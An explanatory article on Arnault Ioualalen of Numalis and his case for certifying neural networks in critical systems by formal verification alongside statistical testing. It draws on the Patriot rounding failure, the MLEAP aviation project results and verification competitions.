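# Arnault Ioualalen's public views on AI certification, formal verification and trustworthy AI

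## Who is Arnault Ioualalen, and what does he mean by trustworthy AI?

Arnault Ioualalen is a French computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Numalis, a software company in Montpellier. He also edits ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks, meaning their ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change. He argues that a neural network in an aircraft, a train or a weapon needs mathematical proof as well as testing, and that technical standards can turn the general duties in European AI law into checks a company can carry out.

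Few sentences in the public record are Ioualalen's alone. Numalis wrote most of the accounts of his talks, and he wrote the longer technical documents with others. A company notice may well reflect its chief executive's views, but it is weaker evidence of them than a quotation.

### From rounding errors to a company

According to his speaker biography for SIDO, a technology fair in Lyon, Arnault Ioualalen earned master's degrees in computer research and mathematical research, then a doctorate in computer science, and spent a period teaching and doing research at the University of Perpignan. He worked on numerical accuracy with his doctoral supervisor, Matthieu Martel. Computers can't store most real numbers exactly, so they round them to a fixed number of digits, and the size of the resulting error depends on how the programmer wrote the formula. Suppose a machine keeps three significant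 digits and has to add 1000 + 4 + 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010, which is much closer to the exact answer of 1008 that both orders give without rounding.

In 2012 Ioualalen and Martel published *A New Abstract Domain for the Representation of Mathematically Equivalent Expressions*, which is about making a computer automatically find a more accurate way to write a formula. The approach belongs to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program or model has a property for every input in a stated set. It uses abstract interpretation, which follows a whole set of inputs through a computation by enclosing the set in a simpler shape. Numalis later applied abstract interpretation to neural networks.

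According to Numalis' own history, *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests*, Ioualalen and Martel founded the company in 2015 to industrialise the doctoral work and make critical avionics code more accurate. The history cites two accidents to show why such work is needed. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded 39 seconds after lift-off because its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one that could not hold it. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed in Saudi Arabia, an accident closer to what Ioualalen studied as a doctoral student.

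### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The company says a small clock error sent a Patriot missile 600 metres off course, but the battery never engaged its target. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the battery's radar was looking in the wrong place for an incoming Iraqi Scud, which then hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Saǧlam reports in *Deadly Round-Off Error* that another 98 were injured.

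The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer converted that count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost roughly 0.000000095 seconds. The system had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the accumulated error was 0.343 seconds.

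A third of a second matters when the target is moving at five times the speed of sound. According to GAO, the range gate, the patch of sky the radar searches next, had shifted by 55 metres after 8 hours of running, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100. Beyond about 20 hours, the target fell outside the gate. The company's figure of 600 metres is the right order of magnitude. A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds, so GAO must have assumed a faster missile for the 687 metres in its table.

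Rounding was only part of the cause. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times have the same proportional error, the difference between them is almost exactly right. Skeel found that programmers adapting the software for fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the half-dozen places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. The Patriot project office had also received Israeli data showing the drift two weeks before the strike, but Army officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to matter. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran the day after the strike. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

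The example supports Ioualalen's outlook, with the qualification that a proof covers only the conditions specified for it. Before any battery left the factory, an analysis of the conversion could have bounded the error for every running time. But somebody would have had to ask about a run of 100 hours, and the designers had expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place. Engineers call the stated range of conditions for a system's use its operational design domain, and the battery in Dhahran was far outside it.

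### The move to neural networks, and who paid for it

With support from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, Numalis extended its work from conventional code to validating neural networks. The missile manufacturer MBDA, which had backed a Numalis pilot site for some years, became a minority shareholder in a deal that Numalis announced in December 2019. Numalis had a team of 12 at the time. According to a later, undated slide deck, it had 23 full-time staff and its main product was Saimple, which analyses a trained model mathematically.

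In November 2023 Numalis (2023) announced a funding round of 5 million euros. The investors were Definvest, a fund of the French armed forces ministry run by the public investment bank Bpifrance; 115K, the venture capital fund of La Banque Postale; MBDA again; and Safran Corporate Ventures, the investment arm of the aircraft engine maker. Ioualalen's quoted statement is mostly commercial. He said the money would help turn a technological lead into sales, with France and Europe as the priority for 2024 and North America and Asia also under consideration.

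He therefore has a direct financial interest in what he recommends. He sells software for proving robustness and edits the standards that describe how to assess it, and every regulator who asks for such proof enlarges his market. Several of his backers are in the industries that would have to buy and use the tools, which gives them some reason to care whether the tools work. Their investment is evidence that large engineering firms take the approach seriously, but it is little evidence of how much the approach can prove.

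### Why a neural network is hard to certify

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces a few scores, say one for "runway" and one for "no runway". A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the scores mostly match the labels. The finished network may hold millions of weights, and an engineer who reads through them will not find a rule about runways.

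The Patriot's faulty routine was specified as multiplying the count by one tenth, so a reviewer could compare the code with that specification and measure the error. A specification for a runway detector would have to define a runway in terms of pixels, at dusk, in rain and from every angle of approach. An engineer who could write that definition would have little need to train a network. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French public research institute CEA-List, treats the specification of neural networks as an important research topic to address at the level of programming languages.

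This problem affects certification, which is a formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that a product, process or person meets set requirements. Those requirements must be precise enough to check. For conventional airborne software, the applicant writes them down, traces each one to the code that implements it, and shows by review, test or proof that the code meets it. The tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* describes the use of formal proof as well established in industry for certifying critical applications, and presents machine-learned components as the new difficulty.

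Ioualalen said much the same at AI & Society, a French conference series, in early February 2020. Numalis quotes him as saying that some sectors still wanted new techniques for validating neural networks, because their certifications set objectives "still difficult to achieve with current techniques". He attributed the difficulty to the limits of current techniques, though he did not name the techniques or the sectors. His career suggests he would respond by building better techniques and writing them into standards, rather than by loosening the objectives for AI or keeping neural networks out of critical functions. This fits his view that tests on sample inputs cannot fill the gap alone.

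### What "trustworthy" covers

Ioualalen himself came closest to defining trustworthy AI that same month, when he commented on MBDA's investment in his company. In Al Defaiya's *MBDA, Numalis to Build Tomorrow's Explainable AI Systems* (2020), he said that the company's tools formally measure the robustness of AI systems and help explain their behaviour. Robustness and explainability have remained the two parts of the idea since then. Business France's *Numalis*, a profile for a Paris trade fair in June 2026, still lists them as the two issues that slow the adoption of AI.

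Numalis uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. An undated company slide deck describes it as a model's ability to keep its decisions stable when something disturbs the input. In the deck's example, the user gives Saimple a picture of a runway and specifies a type and strength of noise. The program encloses every version of the picture that this noise could produce in one mathematical shape, passes that shape through the network, and reports whether the answer is guaranteed to stay "runway" for all of them. The guarantee covers only the disturbance the user specified, so it would not apply to snow on the lens unless the user had specified snow.

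Explainability means showing a person why the model decided as it did, for instance by marking which parts of a picture led it to answer "aircraft". The deck lists such relevance measures under formal methods, next to stability, but they are softer evidence because a person still has to judge whether the marked pixels were a good reason for the answer. They can be very useful during development, since an engineer who sees that a network recognises aircraft by the sky behind them knows what to fix.

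In the deck, Ioualalen's standard case is a model that does one narrow task inside a larger machine, rather than a general-purpose chatbot. Saimple works with neural networks and several older types of model, and handles images, time series such as sensor readings, and tables of data. The deck lists language applications only as ongoing research.

In 2019, the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI drew up a much wider list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Ioualalen's use of the term covers technical robustness and much of transparency. In slides that credit the expert group, the company tries to cover more of the list by presenting formal proof as a way to ensure transparency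 and accountability, and explanation as a way to find bias.

Part of that is reasonable, since showing what drives a decision can expose bias in the data. But stability and fairness are different properties. A credit model that rejects every applicant from one district will keep doing so however much noise anyone adds to the other fields of the form, so it would pass a robustness check. A proof about a network also can't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. His definition makes more sense as a selection of the parts of trust that an engineer can measure, and it suits braking systems better than bank lending.

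Numalis has since expanded its work beyond AI models. In 2024 it helped launch AICET, a test of people's AI skills, with the University of Montpellier, the city's metropolitan authority and the company BionomeeX. The French standards body AFNOR published the accompanying specification that October, according to the University of Montpellier (2024). Numalis' *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset* lists AI governance and staff certification alongside model validation in the company's current offer. These additions cover some of the organisational side of trust, but fairness is still not a separate service.

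### Where he has spoken

His 2020 talks dealt with validation and the case for standards. One was at an AFNET conference, whose theme that year was AI as a question of trust. Numalis summarised the talk in its own words in *Arnault Ioualalen's intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020). According to this summary, he presented ways to validate robustness with formal methods, and robustness validation should be standardised if people are to have confidence in AI where safety requirements are high.

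Defence is a recurring subject. In June 2021 he joined a round table on reliable and embedded AI at PFIA, the annual meeting of French AI researchers. On 10 February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, he sat on a panel at the École Militaire about how to evaluate and qualify AI models for defence and security, with specialists from the ministry's AI agency, the electronics group Thales and the research institute IRT SystemX. The next day he discussed managing AI risks at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. In its account, Numalis lists the subjects and panellists but does not quote him.

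Ioualalen discusses regulation in two interviews. One is the seventh episode of the podcast "IA pas que de la data" ("AI, not just data"). Numalis' *Exchange with Arnault Ioualalen* lists its topics, which include the AI Act, the definition of robust AI, large language models and ISO standards. The other is a conversation for the series "Yuri & Betty". According to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen as a guest in Yuri & Betty*, the conversation's message is that regulation is essential because it gives innovation a framework and protects consumers. This position is unusual for a software start-up but natural for a company that sells help with compliance. A third recording, for the Slice podcast, covers his path from the doctorate to running a business.

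The technical detail is in the documents he wrote with others. Besides the ISO/IEC 24029 standards, the most substantial is a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency from the MLEAP project. Numalis worked on the project with Airbus Protect and LNE, the French national testing laboratory. The three reached the report's conclusions jointly, and neither partner sells Saimple.

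## Why does he think testing alone cannot certify a neural network?

Ioualalen's case against relying on tests alone is that critical uses need strong assurance, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, nobody can try them all, and a small change to an input that passed can produce a wrong answer. No single quotation from him contains the whole argument. Its parts come from Numalis and from EASA's *MLEAP final report* (2024), which he co-wrote for the European aviation regulator. On an undated product page, *Neural network validation*, Numalis concludes that validation "cannot be only about testing, it also has to be about proving".

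### From critical uses to the gaps between tests

Numalis states the first premise on a slide: "In critical applications, 'probably' safe is unacceptable". This makes more sense as a complaint about vagueness than as a literal rule, since "probably" could mean anything from 51% upwards. No airliner could meet the literal rule. Aviation regulators accept that equipment fails, provided that it fails rarely enough, and the usual target for a failure that would destroy an aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. Even a proof leaves some probability in place, because somebody still has to estimate how often real conditions will stay within those the proof covers.

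The second premise holds for all software. A test can reveal a defect, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that there are none. With neural networks, a failed test is also less useful. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that mistakes a cat for a dog. In conventional code, an engineer would look for the faulty line and correct it, but a network has no such line.

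Numalis accepts exhaustive testing where the possible cases form a short, finite list, but images have too many possible variations. The company says that directly testing a whole region "would need millions of evaluations and still be insufficient", which, if anything, understates the problem. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is tiny, but if each pixel may stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, that one image has 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, a number with 375 digits.

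A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make testing inadequate, though. A pollster can estimate the views of 50 million voters from a sample of a thousand, and the margin of error hardly depends on how many voters there are. The argument therefore depends on its last premise, that a network's behaviour at the tested points is a poor guide to its behaviour between them. A beam that holds one tonne and three tonnes will hold two, but neural networks don't reliably work that way. An undated Numalis article describes pixel changes, invisible to the naked eye, that make a model misread a picture, and an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign led a system to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Even the strongest advocates of statistical testing accept that a network may work on several inputs and fail on another that lies among them.

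### What a clean test record can show

A simple calculation, which is not Ioualalen's own, illustrates how much assurance tests can give. Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, passing all *n* tests is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure.

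After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 inputs. For a camera system that classifies ten pictures a second, that would allow an average of one wrong answer every five or six minutes. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean tests. A computer that handles a thousand pictures a second could run them in 35 days, but somebody has to collect the pictures and establish the right answer for each. At five seconds a picture, that would take one person about 475 years. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion tests.

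Other formulas have the same problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) presents a common Bayesian estimate that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the test results. After *n* tests with no failures, the updated distribution has an average of 1/(*n* + 2). For 10,000 tests that is 0.01%, which is lower than 0.03% only because it is an average rather than an upper bound. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion would still take about a billion tests.

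Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Ten thousand frames from a video shot at 30 frames a second cover less than six minutes of one journey, so they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The inputs must also reflect the conditions of real use, in the right proportions. Wiesbrock imagines a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Careful testers would report 94% accuracy if they used 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if they used 100 cats and 900 dogs. Neither figure matches the 90.7% accuracy a customer would get with dogs and cats in the ratio of 3 to 4, roughly that in Germany.

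The MLEAP project ran into these problems with a network that detects lightning damage on aircraft. Its test set held just 11 lightning strikes, of which the network found 7. The data left out some lighting conditions, paint colours and camera angles. The result suggests that the network fell well short of the project's 95% goal, but the test set was too small to show that any network met it, because even finding all 11 strikes would have been compatible with missing almost a quarter of strikes in general. It is also doubtful that the strikes were independent samples, since the 440 in the training set came from only 28 photographs. Airbus Protect, rather than Numalis, led this part of the project.

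The figure of 3 billion tests overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the network alone has to meet the safety target. An aircraft could instead act on a detection only when a second system agrees. If each system is wrong once in 30,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will be wrong about once in a billion cases, and 90,000 error-free tests of each would support that claim. Engineers rarely get the full benefit, because conditions such as fog can make both systems fail at once. But EASA's report also allows for the rest of the system to catch some of a model's errors, so testing is more useful than a calculation for the network alone suggests.

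### How often it fails, and whether it can fail at all

The argument can blur the difference between how often a system will fail and whether it can fail at all. An airline mostly wants to know the failure rate in service, which is statistical and depends on the inputs the system receives. A missile designer may also need to know whether any failure exists within a given range of conditions, because an enemy will look for it.

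Suppose a detector fails on one combination of glare and shadow that occurs naturally once in a billion landings. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, and for ordinary safety purposes that might not matter. But if an attacker can create the combination on purpose, its natural frequency is irrelevant. Ioualalen's position is strongest against such attacks, because only a proof, or a check of every case, can rule out every failure in a region of inputs, so his company's defence customers have good reason to ask for one.

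However, a proof doesn't answer the airline's question. A guarantee that a network's answer is stable around a thousand test pictures gives no failure rate, because future pictures may not resemble any of them. It also doesn't show that the stable answer is correct, which somebody has to check against reality. In its product brochure, *Saimple*, Numalis promises validation "not on isolated inputs but on a domain of use". The phrase suggests that the validation covers everything the system will meet in service, but in practice most proofs about neural networks cover small regions around chosen inputs.

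### The case for putting tests first

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) challenge this view most directly in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft AI Act. Two of them worked at Austrian research institutions and the third for the certification group TÜV Austria, which has its own commercial interest in how Europe assesses AI. They argue that any assessment must centre on random-sample tests in a precisely defined application domain. They hold that nobody can fully prove that a large network functions correctly, so any claim about how it performs in the world has to be statistical. They compare this with medicine, where regulators rely on randomised trials without a complete theory of how a drug acts in the body.

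Nessler and colleagues' procedure starts with a description of the application domain exact enough that an outsider could draw random samples from it. For a medical scanner, this includes the machine's specification and the patients it will examine. A risk analysis then sets the minimum performance, and the tester measures the finished model on fresh random samples. The developers must not learn anything about those samples beforehand. The researchers reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the set will leak into training once money depends on passing.

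This is a better account of testing than the one Numalis argues against. The company is right to be sceptical of test images chosen for convenience. But unlike a proof of stability, a random sample from a well-described domain supports a numerical claim about every future input from that domain, including untested ones.

Nessler and colleagues also concede points that support Ioualalen's case. They write that random tests can't measure the risk from deliberate attacks, because manipulated inputs usually lie outside the domain from which the tester samples. They mention formal verification as an option where engineers can state an explicit specification. They also admit that the effort of gathering very large samples is inevitable for many applications, though this doesn't help a manufacturer who needs 3 billion samples. The remaining disagreement is largely about priority. They put protection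 against attacks second to statistical quality, which is reasonable for a medical scanner but questionable for a weapon.

Their approach also depends on knowing the domain. MLEAP's researchers found that objectively estimating whether data are representative requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what one wants to observe, and none of the tools they tried measured this directly. Wiesbrock proposes building a model of the operational design domain, for instance a railway line with its weather, signals and crossings, and attaching a probability to each feature. The tester can then draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many are enough. This makes the assumptions visible, but the result still depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

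Statistical methods are also improving. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of encountering a failure that no earlier test has revealed. Unlike the 3/*n* rule, the bound doesn't require a run without failures, and it remains valid when the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. A more general version allows for an imperfect automatic judge of what counts as a failure. These advances help people plan test campaigns, but the methods still give only a probability.

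Some critics accept Ioualalen's premises but reject his remedy. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), verification can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems but not in AI systems. That claim is too sweeping, because engineers have proved limited properties of some networks. If it were true without exception, the weakness of testing would be a reason to keep neural networks out of critical functions, not to buy a proof tool.

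### Testing in the report he co-wrote

Ioualalen's technical work is more favourable to testing than the slogan. He led the Numalis team in MLEAP, and according to Numalis' *MLEAP project* that team was responsible for robustness, the part of the study that compares methods of evaluation. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP Final report* sorts them into three groups. Statistical methods calculate measures such as accuracy on a set of test data. Empirical methods, such as field trials, depend at some point on expert judgement. Formal methods supply proofs. The summary rates them as follows:

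| Property | Statistical methods | Empirical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Usable, with limited confidence | Suitable |
| Bias (systematic error) | Suitable | Not well suited | Not well suited |
| Variance (how much results shift with the training data) | Suitable | Not well suited | Not well suited |
| Corner cases (rare, difficult inputs) | Suitable | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Usable in combination with statistical methods |
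| Relevance (which parts of an input drive the answer) | Not suitable | Expert judgement | Suitable in combination with empirical assessment |
| Reachability (which states the system can get into) | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

These are advance judgements by the project's experts, not scores from an experiment, and they don't commit the regulator. They are still good evidence of Ioualalen's considered view because they go against his company's interest. His company sells formal analysis and led the work on robustness, yet the resulting table rates statistical methods higher on three of the six properties. The report is much more critical of empirical methods, which it considers mainly for low-criticality applications.

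The good rating for corner cases is surprising, since random sampling works worst for rare events. The rating is probably good because MLEAP's statistical methods include generating difficult inputs and adding them to the test set. This finds more failures, but the enlarged set no longer represents real use, so the tester can't apply the 3/*n* rule to it. Nessler and colleagues allow a similar step, drawing more samples from critical regions, provided the tester adjusts the performance measures to account for this.

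MLEAP recommends combining the methods, and the standards series Ioualalen edits includes a part on statistical methods. Numalis isn't consistent about this. It urges customers in its *Saimple* brochure to "replace empirical validation methodology by formal methods", but one of its slides shows testing and proving side by side as inputs to the same audit report. *Neural network validation* acknowledges that testing "will be enough in some cases", and recommends formal proof in those cases partly to deal with an examiner's objections.

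## What can formal verification prove about a neural network, and where does it stop?

Formal verification can prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a stated region. When a network has only a few inputs, the region can cover every condition in which the system has to work. For pictures and sound, it is usually a small neighbourhood around one example. Ioualalen helped document both results in the MLEAP project, and newer tools have since extended these limits.

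### From a runway picture to a proof

The runway diagram in Numalis' slides illustrates abstract interpretation. Once the program has enclosed all the noisy versions of the photograph in one shape, it calculates what each layer of the network does to that shape. The exact result soon becomes too complicated to track, so after each layer the program may substitute a simpler shape that contains it. This over-approximation includes every output the network could produce, and perhaps some it couldn't.

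After the last layer, the program checks where the final shape lies relative to the decision boundary. If the whole shape is on the "runway" side, the network classifies every noisy version as "runway". If part of it crosses the boundary, the diagram's label is "Not guaranteed to classify as runway". The network may still classify every noisy version as "runway", because the part that crosses may contain only outputs the network never produces.

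### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network's answer is "runway" when *y* is above 0. At *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, *y* is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the answer is "runway".

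Suppose each input can vary by up to 0.1. The simplest enclosure is an interval for each number. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 0 and 0.4. ReLU changes neither interval, so *y* is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. The whole interval is above 0, so a few additions are enough to prove the answer for infinitely many inputs.

With changes of up to 0.3, the sum lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.8. The resulting interval for *y* is −0.4 to 1.6, which doesn't prove that the answer is always "runway". But it is, because the true range of *y* is 0.2 to 1.4. The false alarm occurs because the calculation ignores that the sum and the difference both depend on *x*₁. Its lower bound combines the smallest sum, which needs *x*₁ = 0.3, with the largest difference, which needs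 *x*₁ = 0.9.

For changes of up to *d*, intervals give a lower bound of 0.8 − 4*d*, which proves that the answer holds for any *d* below 0.2. The true minimum is 0.8 − 2*d*, so the answer actually holds for any *d* below 0.4. A user can therefore trust a proof, but a failed proof may mean either that the network has a weakness or that the shape was too loose.

### Tighter shapes and smaller pieces

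One remedy is a shape that keeps track of shared inputs, such as a zonotope, which can have slanted sides, unlike a box. Suppose the inputs vary by up to 0.25, where intervals give a useless lower bound of −0.2. The difference now runs from −0.3 to 0.7, and over that range ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) never exceeds the straight line 0.7(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.3). The sum is always positive, so ReLU doesn't change it. Substituting the line into the formula gives *y* ≥ 0.3*x*₁ + 1.7*x*₂ − 0.21, which is at least 0.15 everywhere in the region, proving that *y* stays positive there. In this network, the straight-line method works for any change below 0.3, halfway between the limit intervals can prove and the true limit.

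Another remedy is to split the inputs. With changes of up to 0.3, four strips, each 0.15 wide, cover the range of *x*₁. The interval calculation gives a lower bound of 0.05 on every strip, which proves the answer for the whole region. Three strips would give a bound of exactly 0, which isn't enough. But cutting each of ten inputs into four would produce over a million boxes, and a picture has thousands of inputs. Practical tools therefore use branch and bound, which sets aside each piece once it is proved and cuts only the undecided ones.

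### Stability, reachability and relevance

The worked example proves stability. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, defines stability as *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within a chosen distance of *x*. A network that estimates a quantity can't keep exactly the same output, so its output must instead change by no more than a set amount, a requirement the report calls sensitivity.

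Reachability applies to a system that acts repeatedly. For example, a collision-avoidance network advises a turn, the drone moves, and the network receives the new positions. The property holds if no number of these steps can lead from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one, such as a collision. Proving it requires a model of how the drone responds, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

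Relevance ranks the inputs by how much they influence the output. In the small network, *y* equals 2*x*₂ wherever *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. This condition holds throughout the region where the inputs vary by 0.1, so only *x*₂ affects the output there. A program can prove such a ranking, but the MLEAP Consortium accepts that experts may disagree about whether it makes sense. The consortium's technique for proving relevance over a region came from work by Numalis and the European Space Agency that was still unpublished in 2024, which made it hard for outsiders to check.

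### What MLEAP managed to prove

EASA set up MLEAP to find practical ways for companies to meet its objectives for machine learning in aviation. Over two years, the project worked on three aviation systems. One transcribes air traffic control radio, another finds dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and the third, ACAS Xu, keeps drones from colliding. The team also tried formal methods on several models from outside aviation.

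ACAS Xu gave the clearest results. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 artificial neurons, which is small enough for an exact method. The team used Nnenum, an academic tool, to check ten properties, each specifying acceptable advice for a range of positions and speeds. Seven held for every network checked. The tool found 35 counterexamples to one property and one each to two others. Each counterexample is a genuine violation in a specific encounter, which an engineer can examine. The MLEAP Consortium presents this as a success for reachability, but each property covers a single piece of advice, whereas reachability as the Consortium defines it would follow the encounter over many steps.

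Images were much harder to verify. One model, meant to help a space lander, looked for craters in greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. When every pixel could become one shade lighter or darker, the team used zonotopes to prove the answer stable for 1,129 of 1,312 images. With polytopes, which are tighter but need more computation, the total was 1,212. At two shades, the totals fell to 72 with zonotopes and 157 with polytopes. The team could not tell how much of the fall came from weaknesses in the model and how much from the imprecision of the shapes. But at least 85 of the zonotope failures at two shades must have been false alarms, because polytopes proved those images stable.

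The same model did better when the disturbance affected fewer pixels. Gamma rays can leave bright streaks on a camera image, and the team modelled a streak as a line of pixels that could take any value up to a set intensity. Even at full intensity, the team proved that the model's answer would not change for 618 of 1,228 images. The proof succeeded for 68% of images in one class but only 25% in the other, which pointed to a training problem. In a separate model of heart rhythms, some of the unstable examples were mislabelled. Formal analysis can therefore help developers find such problems even when it doesn't produce a certificate.

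The team used Numalis' own tool, Saimple, to analyse the dent detector, which has more than 21 million parameters. Saimple found all 105 detections in 48 pictures stable when the pixels in and around each detected object could change by one shade. Larger changes gave no meaningful result because the over-approximation was too loose. The team had also replaced one of the network's internal functions to make the analysis feasible, so the proof applies to a different network from the one in the original application. After the replacement, average precision rose from 52% to 80% on one type of dent but fell from 67% to 15% on another.

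The evidence is even more limited for speech. The MLEAP Consortium describes its formal analysis of a transcription model as a world first, but the stability study covered only one recording, and computing limits stopped it before the noise was strong enough to change a word in the transcript.

In the *MLEAP* project's executive summary, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues conclude that most properties that can currently be verified are local, meaning that they hold only near a chosen example. They also report that few tools can overcome the problem of scale. The full report accordingly gives formal methods a limited role in its recommended mix. It recommends them for checking a trained model's stability in normal conditions, statistics for checking how much the results depend on the training data, and statistics or expert-designed scenarios for extreme conditions.

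These conclusions are more credible than the report's comparison of tools, in which Saimple gets top marks on three properties and no competitor gets them on more than one. The consortium, which includes Saimple's maker, based the marks on documentation, general knowledge and the methods each tool uses. It did not run all the tools on the same problems.

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker, reached a similar view in a study that did not involve Numalis. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes their 2023 work on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Formal methods helped them check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but they found that the tools' scalability and applicability needed more development, especially for models with many inputs. Maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground, so the study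 did not test formal proof on a system that controls an aircraft in flight.

### How far the tools have come since

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives a more independent measure of progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in 2026. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Anthropic's AI, Claude, write the code, came second. CEA-List's PyRAT, which also uses abstract interpretation, came third. Ioualalen's product, Saimple, did not take part, so the competition offers no direct comparison with it.

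A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and some of its problems involve changes to a single pixel, while others involve changes to all 150,528 input values. Proving that a property holds when one pixel changes can be easier for a huge network than proving it for a small network when every pixel changes.

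Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool also proves the answer stable. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results on small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, for two networks that differ in width. Both networks were trained with methods intended to make such proofs succeed. The allowed change is measured in brightness steps out of 255, and the tool had 1,000 seconds per picture.

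| Network and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower, 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Narrower, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider, 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At two steps, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. If every undecided picture turned out to be stable, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one. A regulator who compared only the certified figures might reject the better network because it was harder to analyse. At eight steps, still a modest change, both networks misclassify more than four pictures in ten even without any disturbance. A developer who wants strong proofs about images currently has to give up a lot of accuracy to get them.

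The verifiers can have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems with known answers to catch mistakes. A certifier would need similar evidence about any tool whose proofs it accepts, including Saimple.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

A stable answer can still be wrong. Of the 105 detections that Saimple found stable in MLEAP, the model had misclassified 44.

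The user may also specify the wrong disturbance. The original dent detector's performance dropped sharply when the MLEAP Consortium tested it on blurred and brightened pictures. A proof about changes of one shade does not cover those disturbances. Engineers can also model blur or camera movement, but the range they can verify may be tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

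Another benchmark, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, avoids the difficulty of defining a scene in pixels. Its designers joined the steering network to an image generator, which draws the view from the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier then has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. This is promising for a runway system, but the proof covers only views that the generator can draw, which may not include a flooded taxiway, for example.

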